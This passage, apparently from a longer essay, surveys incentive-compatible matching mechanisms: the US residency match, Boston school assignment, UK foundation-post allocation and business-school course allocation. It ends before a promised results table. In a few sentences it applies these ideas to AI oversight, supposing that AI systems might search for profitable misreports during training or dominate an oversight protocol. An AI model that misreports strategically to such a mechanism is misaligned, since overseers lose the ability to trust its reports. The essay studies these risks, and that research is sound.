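Couples cause a different problem, because they rank pairs of posts. Suppose a programme rejects one applicant to hold an application from someone in a couple. If the other member of the couple then loses their place elsewhere, the couple must move to its next pair of posts. The first programme now has a vacancy and regrets the rejection, which never happens in ordinary deferred acceptance. There may be no stable matching, and the proof that applicants cannot gain by lying no longer applies.

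In the years Roth and Peranson studied, about 4% of applicants took part as couples. Their algorithm brings in applicants one at a time, with couples last, and repairs any instability before it adds the next. When a couple leaves a vacancy, the algorithm goes back to the applicants who would prefer that programme to their current match. This process could loop forever, but it found a stable matching for every year they tried. Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2010), in *Matching with Couples*, later explained why. In a large market with relatively few couples and fairly short lists, a stable matching very probably exists, and a suitable mechanism can find it while making truthful reporting an approximate equilibrium.

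### How many participants could have gained

Roth and Peranson used the lists that participants had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Trying every possible lie for every participant would have taken too much computing, so they tested only truncation, which means cutting off the end of a list. In a market without couples, an applicant who can gain from any lie can gain just as much by truncating their list. Couples could have made this shortcut unreliable. To check, Roth and Peranson deleted everything that applicants had ranked below the post they received, which would change nothing in a market without couples. Only four of more than 60,000 applicants got a different result.

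Roth and Peranson then cut every applicant's list just above the post that applicant had received, so someone who had got their third choice now listed only two programmes. Each applicant either got a better post or ended up with none. They restored the full lists of those who had not improved, reran the match with the other lists still truncated, and repeated this until every applicant whose list was still truncated improved. With the 1995 lists and the new algorithm, 18,170 applicants started with truncated lists and 5,758 of them improved. After 14 rounds, only two were left. Two is an upper bound, since one of them might have gained from the other's truncation.

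They did the same for programmes and for the old algorithm. The table gives the maximum number of participants who could have gained by truncating their lists.

| Year | Applicants submitting lists | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm | Programmes submitting lists | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 3,170 | 15 | 27 |
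| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 3,622 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 3,662 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 3,745 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 3,758 | 14 | 18 |

Over the five years, the new algorithm would have cut the number of applicants who could gain from 74 to 13, out of about 111,000, and raised the number of programmes from 79 to 136, out of about 18,000. The programme figures are probably too high, because a closer look at 1995 reduced that year's count from 36 to 22. Under the new algorithm, between 8 and 32 programmes a year (less than 1%) might also have gained by hiding posts.

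These counts show how many participants could gain, but ε measures how much, and the few applicants involved might gain a lot. In the debate over the new algorithm, people argued that an applicant's first and second choices might be in Seattle and Miami, while a programme might see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates. The match is close to truthful mainly because hardly anyone can know in advance that they could gain by misreporting. An applicant who cuts their list one place too short may end up without a post.

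Roth and Peranson could find the gains because they had everyone's lists and could rerun the match as often as they liked. A residency programme gets one attempt a year and never sees the other lists. An AI system that submits reports thousands of times during training is better placed to search than a programme is, so the fact that few hospitals could gain is only partly reassuring about AI.

The submitted lists could show few remaining opportunities to gain by misreporting because participants had already misreported as cleverly as they could. Roth and Peranson tested this with simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences, every programme had one post, and tastes were completely unrelated. When at least 10,000 applicants each listed 15 programmes, fewer than 0.1% got different matches from the two algorithms. In such markets, only applicants whose matches differ can gain by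 lying when programmes propose, so truthful lists would produce counts about as low as the real ones. Widespread earlier misreporting is therefore not needed to explain the low counts, although the simulations do not prove that the submitted lists were truthful.

### Why short lists leave little to gain

The length of the lists mattered a great deal. When Roth and Peranson let each of 1,000 simulated applicants rank all 1,000 programmes, more than 90% got different matches from the two algorithms. They conjectured that if lists stayed short while the market grew, the share of applicants with different matches would fall to zero.

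Immorlica and Mahdian (2005), in *Marriage, honesty, and stability*, proved this for markets in which each programme has one post. Each applicant lists k programmes drawn at random, and some programmes may be much more popular than others. Each programme ranks all the applicants, in any order. A participant can gain by lying only if it has more than one stable partner, meaning different stable matchings give it different partners. As the market grows and k stays fixed, the expected share of such participants goes to zero.

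This is because a programme gains from lying only if the applicant it rejects displaces someone elsewhere and the resulting chain of applications eventually brings it someone better. The chain stops when it reaches a programme with a vacancy or an applicant with nowhere left to apply. Short lists leave many posts vacant, so in a large market the chain nearly always stops before it returns to the programme that lied.

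For equally popular programmes, Immorlica and Mahdian also prove that the expected number of programmes with more than one stable partner is at most e^(k+1) + k², however large the market is. With lists of five (k = 5), that is about 430. With lists of 15, about the usual length in the residency match, it is nearly nine million, so the bound is no use for a market with a few thousand programmes. The theorem explains why the share of such programmes falls as the market grows, but not why it is already so small, which only the simulations explain.

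Kojima and Pathak extended the result to programmes that have several posts and can lie about how many they have. They assume that applicants' lists and the number of posts per programme stay below a fixed limit, that the number of applicants grows no faster than the number of programmes, and that every programme would accept any applicant rather than leave a post empty. Applicants' preferences must also be independent of one another. Under these conditions, the expected share of programmes that could gain by lying when the others are truthful goes to zero as the market grows, even if each programme knows everyone's preferences.

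A vanishing share can still include the same few programmes every time. Kojima and Pathak show this with a market of any size that contains two hospitals like X and Y. Each of the two has a one-in-three chance of being any given applicant's first choice, and all the other hospitals share the remaining third. With probability 1/36, applicant 1 ranks X first and Y second while applicant 2 does the reverse, and X can then gain by rejecting applicant 1, as before. Adding hospitals does not reduce this probability. The example disproves two of Immorlica and Mahdian's corollaries, which claimed that truthful reporting becomes nearly optimal for every participant.

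It also shows a limit of Azevedo and Budish's envy argument, which works when a hospital has many peers of its own kind, but X and Y have none. Kojima and Pathak rule out such cases with a condition they call thickness, which requires the expected number of reasonably popular programmes with spare posts to grow without limit as the market grows. Truthful reporting is then an ε-equilibrium for any ε, once the market is large enough. An oversight protocol with one or two dominant AI systems could fail this condition, however many minor systems it also had.

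Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, object that these models work only because their short lists leave many participants unmatched. Unless being unmatched is attractive, those participants should be writing longer lists. In their own model, everyone therefore ranks everyone on the other side, in random order. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, participants on each side get on average about their 7th choice in the stable matching that is best for their side, and about their 145th in the one that is worst. Adding one woman removes almost all of the difference between stable matchings, so that in every one the men get on average about their 7th choice and the women about their 145th.

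The extra woman improves the options of the few men who like her. Their current partners have to settle for less, which improves the options of other men, and the effect spreads through most of the market. Hardly anyone is left with more than one possible stable partner, so hardly anyone can gain by lying. Making a balanced market larger is a poor substitute for this imbalance. In a balanced market, the side that does worse gets partners from the top 1% of its lists, on average, only when each side has about 10^43 participants.

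The residency match has more applicants than positions, but its lists are probably too short for the extra applicants to have such a large effect. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, find that the side with fewer participants has a large advantage only when lists are longer than about (log n)². For a market with 43,000 participants on each side, that threshold is more than 100 names. The short-list theorems therefore seem to describe the real match better, even though their numerical bounds are weak.

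When participants have few stable partners, successful lies would also do little harm. Roth (1984), in *Misrepresentation and Stability in the Marriage Problem*, showed that when one side proposes, equilibrium misreporting still produces a matching that is stable under the true preferences. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, assume that people lie only when they benefit from it, and find that every equilibrium gives the receiving side its best stable matching. In the residency match, that would be the best stable matching for hospitals instead of the best one for applicants. But Roth and Peranson compared two algorithms that favour opposite sides, and only about 0.1% of applicants got different matches from them.

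### The British regional matches

British regions faced the same problem as the American hospitals. At one point, students were arranging their first posts more than a year before they graduated. The regions tried several algorithms, and Roth's 1991 study of the British markets compared the schemes that lasted with those that did not. Roth (2009) recounts how evidence from clearinghouses like these informed the American redesign.

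Several regions used priority matching. Newcastle's scheme multiplied the ranks that each side gave the other and made the matches with the lowest products first. A student and a hospital that ranked each other fourth had a product of 16, so their match had lower priority than one between the hospital and its 15th choice, if that student had ranked it first. Students did better to rank first a hospital that was likely to take them, and better still to agree with a hospital in advance to rank each other first. Within a few years, about 80% of the lists in Newcastle contained only one choice, which the two sides had already arranged.

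Newcastle, Birmingham, Sheffield and Edinburgh all abandoned their priority schemes. Edinburgh replaced its 1967 scheme with a stable one in 1969, and that scheme and another stable one in Cardiff were still running when Roth studied them. Cambridge and the London Hospital also kept their schemes, although neither produced stable matchings. Both markets were small, and Roth suggested that social pressure may have discouraged private deals.

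With only eight schemes, local circumstances could easily have affected the pattern. That explanation is less likely because the stable and priority algorithms produced the same contrast in laboratory markets when a bad match was worse for participants than an early one. But the stable schemes did not last. Britain now allocates first posts through a single national scheme, which became less merit-based and more random in 2024, according to STV News' *Medical graduates miss out on Scottish placements as rejections soar*.

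### What happens before anyone submits a list

The American match still uses an algorithm in which applicants propose, and it is now almost twice as large as when Roth and Peranson studied it. In 2025, more than 47,000 applicants submitted ranked lists for about 43,000 posts. But applicants and programmes generally rank each other only after an interview, so much of the competition is over before the algorithm runs.

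No theorem about deferred acceptance shows that honesty is the best policy at that stage. A programme with few interview slots may pass over a strong applicant whom it expects to go elsewhere. In many specialties, applicants can now attach a limited number of signals to their applications to show special interest. Suppose an applicant has five signals, and three of her five favourite programmes would never interview her. She does better to send three of her signals to programmes she likes less. The NRMP forbids programmes from asking applicants how they will rank them, but either side may volunteer a statement of interest, and neither has to follow it when submitting a list.

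Institutions can also keep some places out of the match. Kojima and Pathak quote a New York school official on an earlier, unstable system for assigning pupils, in which a school with 100 places might declare 40 and fill the other 60 privately. They prove that under deferred acceptance such deals also become unprofitable for most institutions as the market grows. But they take the applicants' short lists as given, and in the residency match the lists are short largely because each applicant can attend only so many interviews.

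## School assignment in Boston: gains that did not shrink with size

Until 2005, the public schools of Boston, Massachusetts, assigned pupils by a method similar to the priority matching that Newcastle and other British regions had given up. Economists call it the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance, because each place a school gives out is immediately final. Families could gain a lot by misreporting their preferences, however many other families took part. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) used the city's records to show how families responded.

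### How a truthful family loses its second choice

Families with a child entering kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade ranked up to five schools. The district gave first priority at each school to pupils who already attended it or one of its feeder schools, then to those who had a sibling there and lived within walking distance, then to other pupils with a sibling there, then to other pupils within walking distance, and then to everyone else. At most schools, living within walking distance counted for only half of the places. A lottery broke ties.

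In the first round, each school admitted the pupils who had ranked it first, in order of priority, until it ran out of places or pupils. In the second round, each school with places left offered them to the remaining pupils who had ranked it second, and so on down the lists. A pupil who missed their first choice could not displace a lower-priority pupil already admitted to their second, as they could under deferred acceptance.

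Suppose a city has 100 pupils and three schools. School A has 20 places, B has 30 and C has 50. Forty pupils rank A first, 30 rank B first and 30 rank C first, and only a lottery breaks ties. One of the 40 families values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. If it ranks the schools truthfully, its child has a 50% chance of getting into A. A child who misses A goes to C, because B is already full. Ranking truthfully is therefore worth 0.5 on average. If the family ranks B first instead, 31 pupils compete for 30 places, so the child gets into B about 97% of the time, which is worth 0.77.

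With 100,000 pupils and the same proportions, ranking truthfully is still worth 0.5 and ranking B first is worth almost exactly 0.8, so the gain from misreporting rises slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30. Azevedo and Budish use a similar case to prove that the mechanism is manipulable in the large. There, the popular school can take only a quarter of the pupils who rank it first and the other school can take half, and these odds do not improve as the market grows. A family only needs to know roughly how popular each school is to find a misreport that helps it. Boston published each school's number of places and how many pupils had ranked it first, second and third the year before.

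### What Boston's families did

The district's guide told parents that they would have a better chance of their "first choice" if they considered less popular schools. At a meeting in October 2003, the West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation, advised parents either to put an undersubscribed school they liked first, or to put a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe choice. In the group's emails, parents discussed whether the Philbrick school had become too popular to be worth listing second.

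A school with more first choices than places fills up in the first round, so ranking it second is useless. It can also hurt the pupil's chances, because other schools fill up during the second round. Ranking such a school second is a mistake whatever the family wants, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could look for it without knowing anyone's true preferences. The table shows how many pupils ranked three popular schools first, second and third in 2001–02, with the rest of one zone for comparison.

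| School | Places | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon (elementary, West Zone) | 50 | 151 | 45 | 30 |
| Quincy (elementary, North Zone) | 112 | 187 | 35 | 28 |
| Timilty (middle, citywide) | 263 | 618 | 536 | 388 |
| Other West Zone elementary schools | 940 | 839 | 655 | 604 |

Far fewer families ranked the Lyndon and the Quincy second than first, as they would if they knew that a second choice there was worthless. Past popularity predicted such gaps across the city's elementary schools. If a school had 20 more first choices than places one year, the gap between its first and second choices tended to be 15 pupils wider the next. Officials at first doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. But when the economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without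 priority.

At the Timilty, 536 families wasted their second choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents applying to citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to help them. That is plausible, but the records do not show which parents belonged to a group. The West Zone parents worked out a good strategy from published counts and conversation, without seeing anyone else's list.

Of the 15,135 pupils in the data, 2,910 listed two overdemanded schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 got no school on their list, making up about 80% of all pupils left without one. Much of that reflects the risk of aiming for a popular school at all, so the economists reran the assignment with only the useless second choice deleted. This would have placed 63 of the 782, most of them entering high school. Deleting the first choice instead would have placed 308, though some of their families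 may have thought the risk worth taking.

The count of 63 is small and approximate, since the simulation did not reproduce 6% to 8% of the real assignments. But it leaves out pupils who got a worse school than they could have, and families who gave up a school they wanted because they thought it was out of reach. The data therefore show that families altered their lists much more clearly than they show how much families lost by doing so.

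None of this showed in Boston's headline figures. Between 77% and 86% of pupils, depending on the grade, got the school they had ranked first. With the same elementary school lists, deferred acceptance would have given 73.7% of pupils their stated first choice, compared with 77.9% under the Boston mechanism, so the reform looked slightly worse by this measure. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) shows how misleading the measure can be. In its model of a large market with random preferences, about 63% of pupils get their true first choice if everyone is truthful, but in equilibrium the share falls towards zero as the market grows.

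### Families who did not play

Sincere families can also lose the benefit of their priority at a school. Suppose a pupil has a sibling at school B but truthfully ranks A first and misses it. Pupils with no sibling at B who ranked it first have already taken its places, so the sibling priority does not help. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) proved that when some families are sincere and everyone's preferences are known, strategic families do better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, so they stood to lose from reform.

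Some of them supported it anyway. At a public hearing in June 2005, a parent who had been through the process 12 times said he had to tell callers not to rank their true first choice first, and that the system was even crueller to parents who were not "savvy". The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field", and the School Committee voted for deferred acceptance the next month.

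Boston could use an exactly strategy-proof rule because the district set the schools' priorities, so only families could misreport. Deferred acceptance gives the proposing side, here the families, no reason to do so. A task force had earlier preferred another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, in which pupils can exchange their priorities at different schools. Top trading cycles is efficient for pupils, which deferred acceptance may not be, but Payzant was uneasy about letting families trade a priority that existed to keep siblings together.

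Knowing the rules helped families, and so did having an outside option, meaning an acceptable alternative if the assignment went badly. Akbarpour and colleagues (2022) found that pupils with an outside option were more likely than others to list popular schools under the Boston mechanism. A family with an outside option loses less if it lists its true first choice and is rejected. The difference disappeared after a switch to deferred acceptance.

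### England and Chicago choose less gameable rules

In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) describe two reforms that, as far as they know, officials made without economists' help. In England, many local authorities let some or all of their schools favour pupils who had ranked them higher, a practice known as "first preference first". The 2007 national admissions code banned the practice. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, said "first preference first" forced many parents to play an "admissions game" with their children's future.

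Chicago changed its school assignment rule in the middle of an admissions round. In autumn 2009, about 14,000 applicants competed for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools. Each applicant listed up to four schools. The district used the Boston mechanism and ranked all applicants in a single order by test score and other marks. Before announcing the results, officials noticed that high-scoring pupils were missing out because of the order in which they had listed schools. They asked everyone to submit a new list and switched to a rule that has pupils choose in turn, starting with the highest scorer.

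This rule is strategy-proof if pupils can list every school, but Chicago kept the limit of four. A pupil whose score is too low for their four favourite schools has to replace one of them with a school within reach, however many pupils apply. The district seemed to recognise the problem, since it told applicants both to rank schools honestly and to identify schools where they had a reasonable chance. The next year it raised the limit to six. English authorities mostly adopted deferred acceptance with short lists. Kent, for example, went from the Boston mechanism with three choices to deferred acceptance with four.

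Both the old rules and the new ones fail strategy-proofness in the large, so it cannot rank them. Pathak and Sönmez instead call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by lying under the first in every situation where someone can under the second, and in at least one situation where no one can under the second. Both reforms were improvements by this test. Chicago's old rule was at least as manipulable as any rule that never denies a pupil their first choice while that school has an empty place or admits someone with a lower score. The test does not measure how much a liar can gain, so a less manipulable rule could still have a large ε.

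Seattle moved in the opposite direction in 2009, when it dropped deferred acceptance and went back to the Boston mechanism. It had adopted deferred acceptance in 1999 but publicised the change so poorly that few people understood it, and in 2007 a parent had to obtain the computer code to confirm which rule the city was using.

### A defence of the Boston mechanism

Several economists later argued that critics had dismissed the Boston mechanism too quickly, because it lets families show how strongly they prefer one school to another. Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each, and three pupils compete for them. All three rank the schools in that order and value A at 1 and C at 0, but two value B at 0.2 and the third values it at 0.8. Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, this difference does not affect the assignment. Each pupil has a one-in-three chance of each school, which gives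 the first two an expected value of 0.4 and the third 0.6.

Under the Boston mechanism, the third pupil does best by ranking B first and is certain to get it. The other two rank A first and each have an even chance of getting it. They now expect 0.5 each and the third pupil gets 0.8, so all three gain from the third pupil's lie.

The three pupils can reach this result only if they can predict one another's lists, which is much harder in a real city. Pathak and Sönmez reply that the comparison of the two rules is very sensitive to assumptions, and that the Boston mechanism causes this sensitivity.

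Theorem 2 of Azevedo and Budish shows how a designer could keep the benefit without asking families to strategise. Families report how much they value each school. A computer tallies the reports, works out what each type of family would do in equilibrium if the tally were the true distribution, and submits the resulting lists to the original mechanism. If Φⁿ is the original mechanism, σ* the equilibrium strategy and emp[t] the tally of the reported types t₁ to tₙ, the new mechanism is

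Ψⁿ(t) = Φⁿ(σ*(t₁, emp[t]), …, σ*(tₙ, emp[t])).

In a large population, one report hardly changes the tally, so a family that lies mainly gets the computer to play a strategy suited to a different type of family. If other families lie, the tally changes and the computer adjusts its strategies to match, so telling the truth remains nearly optimal. A direct mechanism built around one fixed belief lacks this protection. The new mechanism is strategy-proof in the large and produces nearly the same outcomes as the equilibrium it replaces.

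The theorem requires those outcomes to change continuously with participants' beliefs. In pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions, a small change in bids can make the clearing price jump, and Azevedo and Budish obtain only a weaker result for such cases. They also apply the theorem only to a simplified Boston mechanism with a single round, in which each pupil names one school and gets no place if not admitted there.

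They also caution that families may find the procedure opaque and may struggle to put numbers on their preferences, and that its benefit over deferred acceptance may be small, in which case deferred acceptance is probably better because it is simpler. A designer of an AI oversight protocol would face a further difficulty, since σ* depends on the participants' preferences and a developer may not know those of its models.

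### Britain's new doctors since 2024

The UK now allocates new doctors by a rule that resembles the one England banned for schools. Most graduates of UK medical schools begin with a two-year foundation programme, run by regional foundation schools. *What was looked at*, from the UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO), describes the old method, in which the office took applicants in order of their scores and gave each one the highest preference still open. Nobody could gain by misreporting their order of preference.

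Since 2024, each applicant has received a random rank instead, and the computer goes through the applicants twice in rank order, as UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* explains. In the first pass, applicants can get only their first choice. In the second, each applicant still without a place gets their highest preference among the schools with vacancies. This is milder than Boston's rule, because listing an unattainable school second does not reduce the chance of getting the third choice. But applicants still cannot get their second choice if it fills up in the first pass.

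In 2026, six of the 18 foundation schools had more first choices than places, according to UKFPO's *UK Foundation Programme 2027 First preference ratios* (2026). After some early allocations, London had 2.31 first choices per place and Severn, in the west of England, had 1.33. An applicant who ranked London first therefore had about a 43% chance of getting it, and one who ranked Severn first had about a 75% chance. Ranking Severn second was useless, so someone who slightly preferred London could have done better by putting Severn first. Applicants never learn their random rank, but they can see this from the ratios UKFPO publishes.

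Before the change, UKFPO applied both methods to the 2022 lists. DAUK's *Frustration as 25% of medical students not allocated first choice foundation school* reported that the new method gave 79.5% of applicants their first choice, compared with 73.9% under the old one. UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) shows that in practice the figure was 75.4% in 2024, 83.8% in 2025 and 82.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers the 10,810 applicants placed in March and excludes 738 on a reserve list.

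The rule was the same in 2024 and 2025, so the jump between those years must have come from changes in the lists and the supply of places. London gained 158 places, while the share of applicants who ranked it first fell from 27% to 21%. Applicants may have learned to avoid it, or their tastes may have changed, and the lists are not enough to tell which. In 2026, London's share recovered to 23% of those placed.

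The figures for second choices are just as hard to interpret. About half of the applicants who missed their first choice got their second in 2023, under the old method, compared with only around 30% in 2024 and 2025. Popular schools filling up in the first pass could explain the fall, but the share was also around 30% from 2017 to 2021, when UKFPO still used scores, so the new rule may not be responsible.

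In April 2026, a health minister told Parliament that NHS England was reviewing the method, according to Parallel Parliament's *Doctors* (2026). UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* confirms that the next round will use the method unchanged.

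## Course allocation at business schools: a gamed draft, its replacement and the flaws a search algorithm found

Unlike the Boston pupils, who each needed a place at one school, business students each need a whole timetable of courses. According to theorems by Pápai and by Ehlers and Klaus, dictatorships are almost the only rules for this problem that are both efficient and exactly truthful, so business schools have tried other rules. Harvard Business School used a draft in which students could gain by misreporting, no matter how many took part. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania chose a mechanism that is approximately truthful in theory, and ten years later researchers had a computer program fast enough to measure how much students could gain by misreporting to a mechanism of this kind.

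### How to game the Harvard draft

Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the draft that Harvard had used since the mid-1990s to give about 900 second-year students roughly 9,000 places in elective courses. Each student submits a ranked list of courses. A computer puts the students in a random order, which it reverses after each round. In each round, it gives every student in turn the highest course on their list that still has room. After ten rounds, students can exchange courses they no longer want for any that still have places.

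In a small example, three students each take two courses, and each of the four courses, A to D, has two places. Student 1 ranks them A, B, C, D. Student 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, and student 3 ranks them A, C, D, B. If everyone is truthful, students 1 and 3 fill course A in the first round. Student 2 takes B and then has to settle for C.

Student 2 does better by ranking A first, because B will still have a place in the second round. Three students now compete for the two places in A, so she gets both A and B two times out of three. Otherwise she gets B and C, as she would have by being truthful. With 1,000 students of each kind and 2,000 places in each course, a student who is the only one to lie is almost certain to get both A and B, so she gains more from lying in a large school than in a small one.

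Budish and Cantillon prove a general version of this for large populations. If a student takes her ten favourite courses and ranks those that fill up above those that never do, keeping her true order within each group, she always does at least as well as she would by telling the truth. She needs to know only which courses fill up. Every May, Harvard ran a compulsory trial allocation and published the enrolments, with asterisks showing how many times over each full course was oversubscribed.

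Changing the order of the popular courses is riskier. A student who puts her second favourite first because it fills up sooner may lose her favourite. If another student makes the opposite gamble, each may end up with the course the other wanted.

### What the lies cost, and what truthfulness would have cost

In May 2005, before the real allocation, the school asked students to name their five favourite courses in a voluntary poll. Budish and Cantillon treated the answers as truthful and compared them with the lists the same students submitted in July. They had both poll answers and July lists for 456 students, about half the class.

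Demand for 41 of 83 courses had changed significantly by July, rising for some of the most oversubscribed courses and falling for many of the unpopular ones. In a second poll the following January, when students could no longer gain by misreporting, demand differed from the May answers for only 16% of courses, and the differences had no clear relation to popularity. Only 163 students answered the January poll, which made differences harder to detect. Still, the pattern fits strategic misreporting much better than a change of taste, because if students had changed their minds after hearing which courses were good, their new opinions should have lasted.

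Half of the students had one of the two most popular courses as their true favourite, but 68% put one of them first in July. At least 18% of students therefore put one of these courses first when it was not their favourite.

Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft thousands of times with both sets of preferences to estimate the harm from gaming. They also simulated a strategy-proof alternative, random serial dictatorship, in which students go in random order and each chooses all ten courses at once.

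| Rule | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of the ten courses received (best possible: 5.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were truthful | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, with the lists students submitted | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

Misreporting clearly harmed 45% of students and clearly helped about 5%. For nearly all the others, the effect depended on how strongly they preferred one course to another, which the rankings did not measure. After a typical run of the draft, 84% of students could have taken part in trades that left everyone involved better off. These figures are estimates because the poll covered only each student's top five courses. Budish and Cantillon took the order of the rest from the July lists, which probably makes the students look more truthful than they were.

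A serial dictatorship, which is exactly truthful, would have left students worse off than the gamed draft did. Under a serial dictatorship, a student with a good lottery number takes her tenth choice even if it is the first choice of somebody further back, which Budish and Cantillon call callousness. Suppose courses A and B have one place each, and two students want two courses each. One prefers A and the other prefers B. Each values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and anything else at 0. In the draft, each gets their favourite, worth 1. In the dictatorship, whoever comes first takes both, so each student can expect 0.75 on average. In the published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012) reach the same conclusion and design a new draft that reduces the harm from misreporting.

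### Buying a timetable with artificial money

In 2011, Eric Budish proposed a mechanism called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which the earlier classification lists as strategy-proof in the large. Wharton, which has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester, was the first school to use it. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe how it works:

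1. Students report their preferences. At Wharton, they rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses.
2. The computer gives each student a budget of artificial money. The budgets are almost equal but differ by small random amounts.
3. The computer searches for a price for each course, such that the number of students who buy the course roughly matches the number of places.
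4. Each student receives the schedule they like best, according to their report, among all those they can afford.

Small differences between students' budgets break ties. If two students each have 5,000 tokens and both want only the last place in a course, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can. If one of them has 5,010 tokens instead, only that student can afford the place at a price of 5,005. A student may still envy another's schedule, but because the budgets are nearly equal, removing one course from that schedule always ends the envy. In practice, schools often give some students larger budgets. Wharton, for example, gives second-year students more tokens than first-years.

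Wharton's *Course Match User Manual v2.1* describes a student called Lisa, who had 5,000 tokens. Her favourite section of a negotiation course cost 4,900. She had rated another section of the same course almost as highly, so the computer bought that one and had plenty of tokens left for her other courses. In a draft, Lisa would have had to guess whether the popular section was worth an early pick, whereas Course Match chooses for her after the prices are set.

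Students who cannot change the prices can only lose by misreporting their preferences, because the computer would then buy the best schedule for someone with different tastes. Wharton relied on this argument when it introduced the system, telling students in its 2013 training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)" (quoted in Azevedo and Budish). In the 2020 manual, it likewise promised that students need not worry about others gaining an advantage by manipulating the system.

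### What changed at Wharton

Wharton had used an auction in which students bid artificial money for courses over several rounds. Before it switched, Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, tested the new mechanism on Wharton students, using their real preferences over real courses. The main worry was whether students could describe their preferences accurately enough, since nobody can write down a ranking of millions of schedules. To check, Budish and Kessler asked students to choose between pairs of complete schedules and compared their choices with those implied by their ratings.

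The new mechanism did better than the auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, though the differences were modest and a few were not statistically significant. The improvement would have been much larger if students had made fewer mistakes in their ratings. Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, found that students had more trouble saying how much they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred. Students also complained that the mechanism was a black box.

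Wharton adopted the new course allocation system in autumn 2013. The share of students who called the allocation system effective or very effective rose from 24% in the auction's last year to 53% in the new system's first, and the share who thought it allowed a fair allocation rose from 28% to 65%. These opinions, collected in two different years, show that students liked the change, but not whether they reported truthfully or could have gained by lying.

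Wharton still uses the system. According to Wharton's *Course Match* page, students could enter their preferences for autumn 2026 from 1 April to 13 August and received their schedules on 18 August.

### Why 1,600 students may not be a large population

The manual's argument is intuitive, but the theorem behind it guarantees almost nothing for a school of Wharton's size. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, point out that Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 gives a useful bound only when there are many more students than possible types. In this mechanism, a type is a ranking of every possible schedule. The number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of courses, and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of schedules, so the number of students required is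 doubly exponential in the number of courses.

With 50 courses and five courses per student, there are 2,118,760 possible schedules. The number of ways to rank them has about 12.5 million digits. Real schools ask for much simpler reports, but even if students only gave each of the 50 courses one of four grades, there would still be about 10^30 possible reports.

The system that Wharton first used had another weakness. Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist, and the theory only limits the total error. With 300 courses and up to eight per student, the limit would allow every course to be two places over or under its capacity. Since Wharton can't overfill its classrooms, its system raised prices until no course was over capacity. It then gave students extra money, one after another, to spend on the empty places. Budish and colleagues note that nobody has shown this last stage to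 be strategy-proof in the large.

For years, nobody could check whether these gaps in the theory mattered, because finding a profitable misreport means running the allocation many times, and a single run took many cloud servers about a day. When Budish first studied the question by computer, he could handle only examples with two students and four courses.

### A faster program, and a search for profitable lies

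The 2023 paper presents a program that solves even the largest real allocation problems the researchers had in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. Like the older program, it raises the price of courses that too many students want and lowers the price of those with places left. Unlike the older one, it also makes tiny adjustments to the students' budgets, choosing those that bring demand closest to the number of places. In the experiments on misreporting, it could raise or lower each budget by about 1%. On every real problem the researchers tried, it filled the courses exactly, so the extra stages were no longer necessary.

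But these adjustments depend on what students report, so a student might be able to influence her own budget. The researchers therefore added the condition from Theorem 1 as a constraint, requiring that no student envy anyone with a worse lottery number after the adjustments. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof in the large. They expected it to be safe from manipulation in practice too, since even they did not really understand how the program chose among the many possible sets of prices.

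A hill-climbing algorithm then searched for profitable misreports for each student. It started from the report the student actually submitted, tried raising and lowering the rating of each course in turn, reran the allocation after each change, and judged the result by the student's original ratings. It kept the change that helped most and repeated the process until no single change helped. The changes ranged from doubling or halving a rating to multiplying or dividing it by 16,000.

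A student's gain from lying depends on what she knows, so the search covered two cases. In the first, she knows exactly what everyone else will report but not the lottery numbers. In the second, she knows only the overall distribution of reports. To simulate this, the computer draws each other student's report at random from the real ones, so some may appear several times and others not at all. The second case is close to the test for strategy-proofness in the large, except that it uses one realistic distribution and a realistic number of students.

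Even with the faster program, the search had time for only five runs to judge each change, so many of its apparent successes were luck. To remove these, the researchers ran each promising misreport up to 100 more times and kept it only if the gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. They then tested the remaining misreports on another 100 runs and applied the same standard.

The experiment covered three business schools, each with about 50 courses. The table gives the number of students for whom the search found a profitable misreport, with their average gain in brackets.

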